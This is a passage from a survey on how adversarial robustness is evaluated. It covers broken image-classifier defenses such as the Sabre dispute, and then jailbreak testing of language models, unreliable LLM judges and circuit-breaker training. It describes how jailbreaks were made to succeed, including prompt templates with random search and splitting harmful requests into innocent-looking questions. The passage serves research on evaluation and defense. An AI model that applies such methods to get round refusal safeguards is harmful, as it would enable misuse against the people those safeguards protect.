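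Tramèr and colleagues first looked for gaps in the evaluation by Xiao and colleagues, who had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Xiao and colleagues' black-box test used pictures made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed because even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended network itself.

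They then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped around without a steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. To see why, they plotted the network's scores as they moved away from a picture in a random direction. The plot was a series of flat steps with sudden drops between them, all within a change of 0.1%. A gradient taken on a step gives no information about the drop at its edge.

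The slope at a single point was useless, so the attack estimated an average slope over a wider region. At each step it drew 20,000 random changes to the picture, of roughly the size the threat model allowed, and combined the results. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack needs around two million evaluations of the network per picture, far more than PGD, but the threat model set no limit on computing, so the claim was false. Adversarial training alone would have given over 40% accuracy on a network of this type, so the new layers had removed nearly all of its benefit.

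Averaging the slope would not help against every defense, because gradients are not always the problem. They were not the problem with another of the thirteen, asymmetrical adversarial training. It uses adversarial examples to train one detector for each class to reject pictures of other classes that an attacker has disguised as its own. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects the picture. Tramèr and colleagues expected the defense to survive and wrote that its designers seemed to have done everything right.

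The designers' attack had the wrong objective. Once it had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But the attacker only has to fool the detector for the label the classifier has just given. If that label is "cat", raising the "truck" detector's score wastes part of the small change the attacker may make. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, pushed the classifier to that class, raised the matching detector's score, and then repeated this for each of the other wrong classes. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and restarting from ten random points changed accuracy by only about one more percentage point, which is partly why they think 11% is close to the true figure.

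The decisive change was different for other defenses in the group:

| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaging the slope over a wide region |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Larger and more numerous steps, then a different type of attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removing final operations that caused rounding errors |
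| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging gradients through the random mixing step |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Averaging over the random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (second version) | 55% | 37% | Attacking one wrong class at a time |

Ensemble diversity combines several networks trained to disagree with one another, and its designers tested it against smaller input changes than those used to test the other defenses. Tripling the attack's step size cut the defense's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 cut it to 10%. Several of the defenses kept some accuracy under attack, but in most of these cases it was about the same as or lower than the network's accuracy without the defense.

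Tramèr and colleagues end with an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. They therefore treat old attacks, including adaptive attacks on earlier defenses, as sanity checks, and argue that nobody can automate the search for a new defense's weak point.

### An automatic attack and a public leaderboard

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, and blamed the need to tune every attack by hand. To automate as much of the evaluation as they could, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user has nothing to tune.

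Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped, and then continue from the best point found so far. One of them also uses a new loss function:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

The z values are the classifier's logits, y is the correct label, and π1 and π3 are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Because of the division, scaling the logits doesn't change the loss. Logits of 5, 0 and −1, with the first class correct, give a loss of −5/6. If a defense makes them 100 times larger, as defensive distillation did, the loss is still −5/6, while the gradient of the ordinary loss rounds to zero. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under PGD with the ordinary loss, but only 41.16%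 with the new loss.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to a picture that flips the model's label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. AutoAttack counts the model as fooled on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, nearly all from recent conference papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for 48 of them and 0.03 points higher for the other. It dropped by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. One MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from about 47% to 44.04%, but it was still more accurate than several newer defenses that had reported better results. AutoAttack used no knowledge of how the individual defenses worked,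 so much of the overestimation must have come from weak standard attacks.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all. Croce and Hein list a reported accuracy of 52.4% for this defense. AutoAttack left 18.50%, but the tailored attack had left 0.16%. The individual results showed a familiar warning sign, because Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, beat every white-box attack. It left 20.44%, while the two PGD attacks left 39.99% and 32.34% and FAB fooled the network on no pictures. A careful reader could have guessed from this that 18.50% was too high.

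Tailored attacks do not always outperform AutoAttack. AutoAttack reduced the adversarially trained ME-Net to 26.3% accuracy, compared with 32% for the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues, although the two groups may not have tested identical networks. Researchers who tailor an attack to a particular defense can also stop too early. It is safest to run both, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It can't be applied directly to many defenses, such as those that detect adversarial examples and refuse to classify them.

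AutoAttack then became the basis of a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack within standard limits, such as a change of 8/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10. To keep the rankings reliable, it excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop before answering. These correspond closely to the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had described. The rule may keep out some good defenses, but Croce and colleagues accept that bias because they know of no standard test that works on such classifiers. They also warn readers when AutoAttack's result looks unreliable, invite outsiders to submit tailored attacks, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each entry.

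In a 2021 snapshot of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top network, which was trained with extra images, had 92.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.56% under attack. The best network trained without outside data had 64.58% under attack. By the same measure, progress had been quick and then slower, from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 59.53% for the best 2019 network, 65.87% for the best from October 2020, and 66.56% for the best from March 2021. The last gain was only 0.7 points, but two entries five months apart are weak evidence of a plateau.

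*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones, which RobustBench leaves out, and its results suggest that the gap in accuracy on unmodified images is slowly narrowing. Robust networks are still substantially less accurate, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Researchers disagree about whether the gap will close. Some have argued on theoretical grounds that robustness must reduce accuracy, and others that better training can reconcile the two. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

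### Certified robustness

All these figures are upper limits. A certificate gives a lower limit. A classifier f is certifiably robust at a picture x if someone can prove that f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d that the threat model permits. Its certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. So, on any given set of pictures,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

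When a network's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, the certified accuracy was 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. No attack within the same perturbation limits can take the network below 93.32% on those test images. It was also the most robust MNIST network in the study.

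Results this good are hard to get on more complicated pictures. Randomized smoothing, a widely used method, shows where the difficulty comes from. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer would come up with probability at least p, where p is more than a half, then no change smaller than

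R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. R is a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A larger p gives a larger guarantee.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose that σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. The defender can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 0.62. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation and raises R only to about 0.95. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and an attacker who may change each of them by 8 out of 255 can move it a distance of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover the standard threat model. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the classifier less accurate, because it would have to recognize much noisier pictures. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*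 describes the same drawbacks, heavy computation and guarantees that typically don't extend far enough to cover even changes too small to see.

### Sabre

By 2024, anyone evaluating a defense had a checklist, thirteen worked examples and an attack that needed no tuning. In May of that year, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference, was about to present a defense called Sabre. Sabre filters adversarial noise out of each input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras, who designed it, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini argued in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that the Sabre paper's own figures showed the evaluation was wrong.

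In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini noted that one reported figure put Sabre's accuracy on MNIST at over 60% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. The highest possible accuracy is about 10%, because at that limit an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square.

A table for Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words, contained a different impossible result. Sabre was 83.57% accurate with no attack, 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy. The 20-step attack also did less damage than the one-step attack, which the 2019 checklist lists as a sign of a faulty attack.

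A third problem took some knowledge of the field to notice. Diallo and Patras reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, where Mądry and colleagues had measured 89%. The low baseline made Sabre's improvement look much larger.

To show that the problems were visible, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, then asked it for one concerning thing about a particular paragraph or figure. GPT-4 correctly identified both impossible results. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because Carlini had already chosen where GPT-4 should look, but it still suggests that a reviewer who had read the checklist could have spotted them without rare skill.

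Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, so attacked inputs could end up cleaner than untouched ones. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the inputs unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used. Diallo and Patras accepted the theory about the 0.5 limit but said it didn't guarantee that any attack method would find the changes it describes. Their claim covered every permitted attack, though, and anyone can turn an image into a grey square within that limit.

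The paper introducing the Sabre defense used "adaptive attack" in an unusual sense. It claimed that Sabre was nearly as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but "adaptive" there meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, as AutoAttack does. The paper treated designing an attack specifically for Sabre as out of scope. A reader who knew the usual meaning would have taken the claim to be much stronger than it was.

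Diallo and Patras had mistakenly wrapped Sabre's filter in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which replaces a step's gradient with that of a simpler function. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, so the replacement discarded useful information and misdirected the attack. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%. It fell to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

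Diallo and Patras accepted that the attack worked and changed the code. They did so three times, and Carlini broke each new version:

| Version | What the designers changed | What Carlini changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | | Removed the replacement gradient | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| First repair | Rounded pixel values before filtering | Added a replacement gradient for the rounding | 0% on CIFAR-10, about 79% on MNIST |
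| Second repair, late May 2024 | Rounded inputs to eight levels inside the filter | Skipped the rounding while searching for an attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third repair, June 2024 | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of every step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The first repair used a rounding function whose slope was meant to be useful but pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it moved away from adversarial examples. The 79% on MNIST is the only substantial accuracy that survived, and it came from the rounding rather than Sabre's filter. On MNIST the rounding turned every pixel fully black or fully white, which researchers had shown in 2017 is enough to limit attackers to a 13% success rate. Carlini succeeded 21% of the time against Sabre with the rounding. For the CIFAR-10 result on this version, he trained a network himself with the published code, because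 the designers hadn't released theirs. The designers responded that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment, which became the second repair.

The explanations for the repairs conflicted. Diallo and Patras had said that rounding was a necessary part of the original defense, accidentally left out of the released code. In June they removed it and said that the version without rounding matched their original experiments. Carlini ran that version with their own attack and got 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the paper had reported 93%, so that version can't have produced the published results. Diallo and Patras did not confirm his last attack, although he offered them the altered images to check, so he is the only source for that result. However, the change is a single minus sign in public code, so it is easy to test.

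IEEE S&P had accepted a similar paper the year before. It reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace the picture with any other. In the blog post, Carlini suggests that reviewers don't realize how hard the problem is. By contrast, he says, even someone who knows little about theoretical computer science would ask an expert to check a claimed solution to its most famous open problem. He also thinks that reviewers, who are unpaid volunteers, may have had too much to read, and that bold claims attract them more than marginal improvements do.

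These two papers show that acceptance by a leading security conference is weak evidence for a robustness claim. Both were accepted even though the errors were in the published figures and reviewers had had a checklist describing them for years. Two papers are too few to estimate how often peer review fails, especially since Carlini wrote about them because they were so obviously wrong. Knowing who has attacked a defense, and how, is a better guide to whether it works than knowing where it was published.

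### Whether real attackers work this way

A sceptic could object that much of this effort went into an artificial problem. Few criminals calculate gradients, and hardly any care whether they change a pixel by 8 or 9 out of 255. Carlini and colleagues conceded much of this in 2019, citing Gilmer and colleagues among others. Someone modifying malware needs it to keep working and escape detection, but doesn't care whether it resembles the original. Altered road signs are a standard example of a threat to self-driving cars, yet attackers may have little financial reason to cause crashes. Where attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm, users may be better off with an undefended classifier that is more accurate on ordinary inputs.

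Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying robustness, only one of which involves a real attacker. The others are to find a system's worst case and to compare machines with people. Most small changes to an image don't fool people, although some seem to when people have very little time to look. Studying small pixel changes also lets researchers define failure precisely, so others can refute their claims.

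This answers the objection for research, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to install a particular spam filter. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attacks. They advise anyone building a defense for security reasons to choose a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. They would want a worst-case test for a self-driving car's vision system but would expect a very different evaluation for a spam filter whose workings the attacker can't see.

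It also doesn't matter whether an attack is realistic if the defense's designer chose the threat model. Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.0% accuracy against changes of up to 8 out of 255, but the actual figure was 0.16%, so the claim was wrong whether or not a criminal would ever attack a classifier this way. By 2024 the practical stakes had grown too. Carlini pointed out that companies were running products that depended on their models' robustness, and asked how researchers could evaluate defenses for those products if they could not tell 90% accuracy from zero on the simplest datasets.

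## Why refusal in language models is harder to test, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot users rely on the safety claim that the chatbot will refuse to help with certain harmful things. Testing that claim is harder than testing an image classifier because there is no correct label to check an answer against and no natural limit on what an attacker may type.

### Refusal training and the first tests

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then fine-tune it, adjusting the same weights on a smaller, curated set of conversations until it tends to give answers that people judge safe and decline requests that people judge harmful. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, call this stage safety alignment or refusal training.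 This training makes the model likely to refuse a harmful request, but it doesn't necessarily remove anything the model learned from the documents. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

For a harmful request R, Andriushchenko and colleagues write the attacker's task as

find a prompt P such that judge(M(P), R) = yes

M(P) is the model's response to the prompt P, and the judge is whatever procedure decides whether that response fulfils the request R. An adversarial image x′ had to stay close to the original and satisfy f(x′) ≠ y, meaning that the classifier's output differed from the correct label y. A prompt can be any text, and whether it succeeds depends on the judge's decision instead of a correct label.

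In 2023 researchers tested refusal much as others had tested the early classifier defenses, by running existing attacks on a fixed list of harmful requests and counting the successes. Zou and colleagues published a list, AdvBench, and an attack, GCG, which uses gradients to choose text to add to a request. At first, researchers counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a set of standard refusal phrases. Some models did fairly well on these tests. According to figures Andriushchenko and colleagues collected from other papers, the best earlier attacks had succeeded on 30% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, 38% for the 70-billion version and 61% for Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

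### Attacks fitted to each model

Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tailored a simple attack to each model, but not to each request. They wrote a standard prompt that could hold any harmful request, and changed it for models that resisted. Where they could see the probabilities a model assigned to its next token, they added an automatic trial-and-error search guided by those probabilities, with up to 10,000 steps and up to ten restarts. The search used no gradients, even on models whose weights were public. Anthropic's models returned only text, so the researchers used a feature of the company's interface or reused an attack that had worked on one of OpenAI's models.

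On 50 requests from AdvBench, the attack success rate was 100% for all fourteen models in the main comparison. One of them, R2D2, is the closest counterpart to Mądry's adversarially trained image network. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, and the best earlier attack on it had a 61% success rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it was very sensitive to a different style of prompt. Similarly, the classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack had been vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

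A response counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave it 10 out of 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues also read the responses and found a significant number of false positives for Claude 2.1, so its 100% success rate is too high. Fifty requests is a small sample, but fifty successes in a row would be unlikely if the true rate on similar requests were below 94%. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are a poor guide to current ones, but they are more informative about the earlier tests. The measured rate for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat rose from 30% to 100% with no change to the model, although part of the rise may come from differences in the requests and judges.

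### From pictures to text

Adaptive attacks had exposed the same kind of overestimate in image classifiers, and researchers had developed a reasonably reliable way to test them. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what made that testing reliable is missing for language models. Their position paper carries some weight because the other two co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the classifier defenses.

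Evaluators can count a classifier's errors by comparing its answers with the labels, but there is no formal definition of "harmful" for judging a language model's answers. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. A harmful output also doesn't always reveal a new vulnerability, since a model may just be repeating harmful text that the user supplied and asked it to repeat.

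Tests of image classifiers needed a limit on pixel changes because replacing the picture changes the correct answer. A language model should never give harmful instructions, whatever anyone types, so every possible text is a legitimate attack. In the notation used earlier, the set A of permitted attacks is unbounded, and a tester's list S covers a tiny fraction of it. Two defenses tested on different lists are hard to compare, and it isn't clear what a mathematical certificate would have to cover. Attackers who have the weights may also retrain the model, which threat models for classifiers ruled out.

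Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually, following the slope of the loss, but can only replace a word with a different one. The goal is hard to express as a number, so researchers have generally searched for inputs that make the model likely to begin its answer in a compliant way. A compliant opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, and failing to get one doesn't rule out other attacks. Rando and colleagues describe these searches as close to random, and say that human experts often find the strongest attacks.

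This affects defenses as well as tests. Adversarial training worked on images because PGD came close to finding the worst permitted change at every training step. With text, developers can train only against known attacks, as R2D2's developers did.

Results are also harder to reproduce. Mądry and colleagues published their networks, so Athalye, Croce and others could attack them years later. Many important language models run on a company's servers, where the company may update them without notice and add filters that outsiders can't see. Developers often patch a model soon after someone reports an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models stopped working after a change to the interface setting they depended on. Such changes protect users, but afterwards nobody can check the original result or tell whether the model itself has improved.

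### Objections, and an exchange in Vienna

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their argument, including that the field looks less successful only because it is attempting something worthwhile. Researchers could have invented an equivalent of the pixel limit for text, such as letting attacks add only a fixed number of words. They mostly didn't, perhaps because they had moved on from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues reply that papers about real vulnerabilities can be valuable without a precise definition of harm, but that papers meant to advance scientific understanding should choose narrow problems that can be stated formally, since a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving broader ones.

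Others think refusal is simpler than classification, because a classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat, whereas a chatbot must only avoid explaining how to build a bomb. A defense might then recognize harmful content inside the model and stop it regardless of the prompt, which is the idea behind circuit breakers. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They add that researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images in a similar way, but the detectors failed.

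It may also be enough for a company to combine several defenses and keep their workings private, so that attacks rarely succeed. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but warn that it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. Finally, newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true of the average attack, but say there has been very little improvement against the worst.

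The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper in its 2026 programme under a new title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The abstract has barely changed. The 2025 version says that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, and the 2026 version says that it "may be failing" to. The new title makes a stronger claim than either version, and the paper's argument doesn't support it. If researchers can't measure robustness reliably, they can't show whether it has improved or stayed the same.

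*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, was published in the same month as the original, so it isn't a reply. Like the original, it warns that research on language models may repeat earlier mistakes, and it recommends breaking the problem into smaller parts that researchers can measure. It is more hopeful, though, and treats the new field as a fresh start with a chance to avoid those mistakes.

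Carlini had made much of this case in a July 2024 talk at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the research organization FAR.AI, sent in a question noting that some people believe text will be easier to defend than images, because text is made of discrete units and pixel values vary continuously. He asked how optimistic Carlini was.

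Carlini agreed that this might make defense a lot easier. An image classifier may take a million continuous numbers as input, while a language model might take a thousand words, each from about a hundred thousand possibilities. That gives about 10^5,000 possible texts. An attacker who can move each of a million pixel values by up to 8 steps in either direction can make about 10^1,230,000 pictures. There are far fewer texts than pictures, but still too many for anyone to try them all.

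He worried that the problem might be easier to solve but the solution much harder to check. He said he could tell in two days whether a new defense for image classifiers worked, but he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to do that for a language model.

Real attackers don't necessarily face the same difficulty as testers. People can find jailbreaks by hand, without gradients, and the attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues were simple. An automatic test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a determined person would also find nothing.

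### Language models as judges

An attack on a language model can produce thousands of responses, more than people have time to read, so researchers usually have another language model decide which ones are harmful. Rando and colleagues identify several problems with these LLM judges. Many count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the response is useless. An attack may also confuse the judge as well as the model, which can make the attack look stronger or weaker than it is. A defense may miss the same harmful responses as the judge. In the extreme case, a developer could put the judge inside the defense and block everything it flags, which would give the defense a perfect score even if it let harmful responses through.

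A comparison of seven small open-weight models shows how much the measured attack success rate depends on the scoring method. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models*, gave each model the same 250 prompts and scored every response in two ways. A simple rule counted an attack as successful unless the response contained a standard refusal phrase or was very short. A language model, Phi-4, classified the same responses as harmful, partly harmful, refusals or confused answers. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

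| Model | Refusal-phrase rule | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the least robust of the seven models when a rule that looks for refusal phrases judges the answers. It is the second most robust when partly harmful answers count as successful attacks, and the most robust when only fully harmful answers do. Much of its poor score under the phrase rule arises because the rule recognized refusals written with straight apostrophes but not curly ones. Niloy and Rahaman found at least 49 refusals by this model that the rule had counted as successful attacks. Without them, the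 model's attack success rate falls from 40.8% to about 21%.

The other two columns aren't reliable either. Phi-4 judged only the first 500 characters of each response, and it was one of the models under test. Nobody has properly checked its verdicts against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Niloy and Rahaman call their headline results provisional.

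*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit that did use human labels. The audit tested five attacks against four open-weight models, using 100 requests drawn at random from the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark's test set. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance. Partial compliance or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 were harmful, which is 22%. The text gives that share as 78%, but its description of the ratings fits only the lower figure.

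The researchers then gave four other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average the judges were right 57% of the time according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a caption. Guessing would have scored 50%. Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't help much. One judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

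These figures describe hard cases. Most attempted attacks end in a plain refusal, which nearly any judge would recognize. The researchers left those out to save labelling effort, so judges would score better on a complete set of responses. The hard cases still matter, because wrongly flagged responses make an attack look more successful than it was. The human standard was also fairly lenient towards the judges, since a response could count as harmful if it showed willingness to help, even if its instructions would have failed.

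Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge worked better, raising average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark built that way leaves out subtler kinds of harm.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, may try a request up to 10,000 times and keep the response that looks most harmful to a judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, independently each time. Over 10,000 attempts it will almost certainly flag at least one, so a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on nearly every request. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The researchers corrected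 each rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This can only lower a rate, not add back harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those.

### Correcting a judge's errors

A fuller correction deals with both kinds of mistake. Suppose that a judge flags a share T of the responses that really are harmful (its true positive rate) and a share F of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). If the true share of harmful responses is t, the judge will report

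reported rate = T·t + F·(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (reported rate − F) / (T − F)

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. If a judge reports a 30% attack success rate, catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%.

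The correction is small here only because this judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel, which they do exactly when a third of responses are harmful. When fewer are harmful, the reported rate is too high, so a reported 12% means a true rate of about 3%. When more are harmful, the reported rate is too low, so a reported 60% means about 71%. A judge like this would make strong defenses look weaker than they are and weak ones look stronger.

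Researchers have to estimate T and F from a sample of responses labelled by people. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. The method also requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rates on the labelled sample as on the responses under test. Lee and colleagues think this is plausible when the judge and its instructions stay the same, but they were evaluating the quality of ordinary answers and didn't consider attacks.

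*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. The correction divides by T − F, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so any error in the numerator grows as the judge gets worse. An error of three percentage points becomes about four if T − F is 0.7, and 30 if it is 0.1. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, T − F is twice the accuracy minus one. The average accuracies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore imply a T − F between 0.06 and 0.14, which makes the formula nearly useless.

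Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates is particularly risky. In a test on biology exam questions, Fiedler found that a judge was much worse at marking one model's answers than another's. Using the same error rates for both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The study did not test judges on harmful text, but safety researchers also compare models using a single judge.

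An attack optimized against the judge makes the problem worse, because it searches for responses that the judge gets wrong. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rate stays at 29% but the attack finds a style of harmless answer that raises F from 10% to 50%. The judge now reports about 59%. A researcher who applies the correction with the old value of F gets 69%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. An attack that finds harmful responses the judge labels harmless would lower T and cause the opposite error.

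No formula can correct for this in advance, because T and F depend on the attack as well as the judge. Researchers can have people label a fresh sample of responses from each attack and model they want to compare, although this brings back much of the human labeling that the judge was meant to replace. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If only 22% of flagged responses are really harmful, as in the human-rated sample, one flagged response is weak evidence that the attack worked. With ten, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to about 92%, assuming that the judge's mistakes are independent. That assumption is doubtful when the responses are similar, because the judge may misclassify them all for the same reason.

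## Circuit breakers under re-evaluation, 2024 to 2026

Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt a language model's internal states when it starts on a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Their designers hoped this would remove the need to list every prompt that might elicit such an answer, which nobody can do. In the designers' tests, published in June 2024, the method looked far stronger than refusal training. In July, two outside researchers raised the success rate of one attack against it from under 16% to 100%.

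### Two training sets and two losses

Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers called a representation. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model must produce certain representations to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. They retrained two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to disrupt those representations. The team included Andy Zou, first author on the GCG attack paper, and Maksym Andriushchenko, whose tailored attacks had just reached a 100% success rate on fourteen models, so inexperience with attacks does not explain what followed.

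The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. Zou and colleagues planned to test on HarmBench, so they removed examples that closely resembled its requests. The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse.

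Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, and a model that is about to refuse isn't in the state the designers wanted to disrupt, so they deleted the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers. They also added examples of proper refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's refusals.

Training compares a frozen copy of the original model, M, with the copy under training, M_cb. For harmful text x_s, the loss is

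L_s = max( 0, cos( rep_M(x_s), rep_cb(x_s) ) )

where rep is the representation in each copy and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original representation were (3, 4), moving it to (4, 3) would lower the similarity only to 0.96, but moving it to (4, −3) would lower it to 0. The maximum with 0 stops the training from pushing any further. For text x_r from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

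L_r = ‖ rep_M(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r) ‖₂

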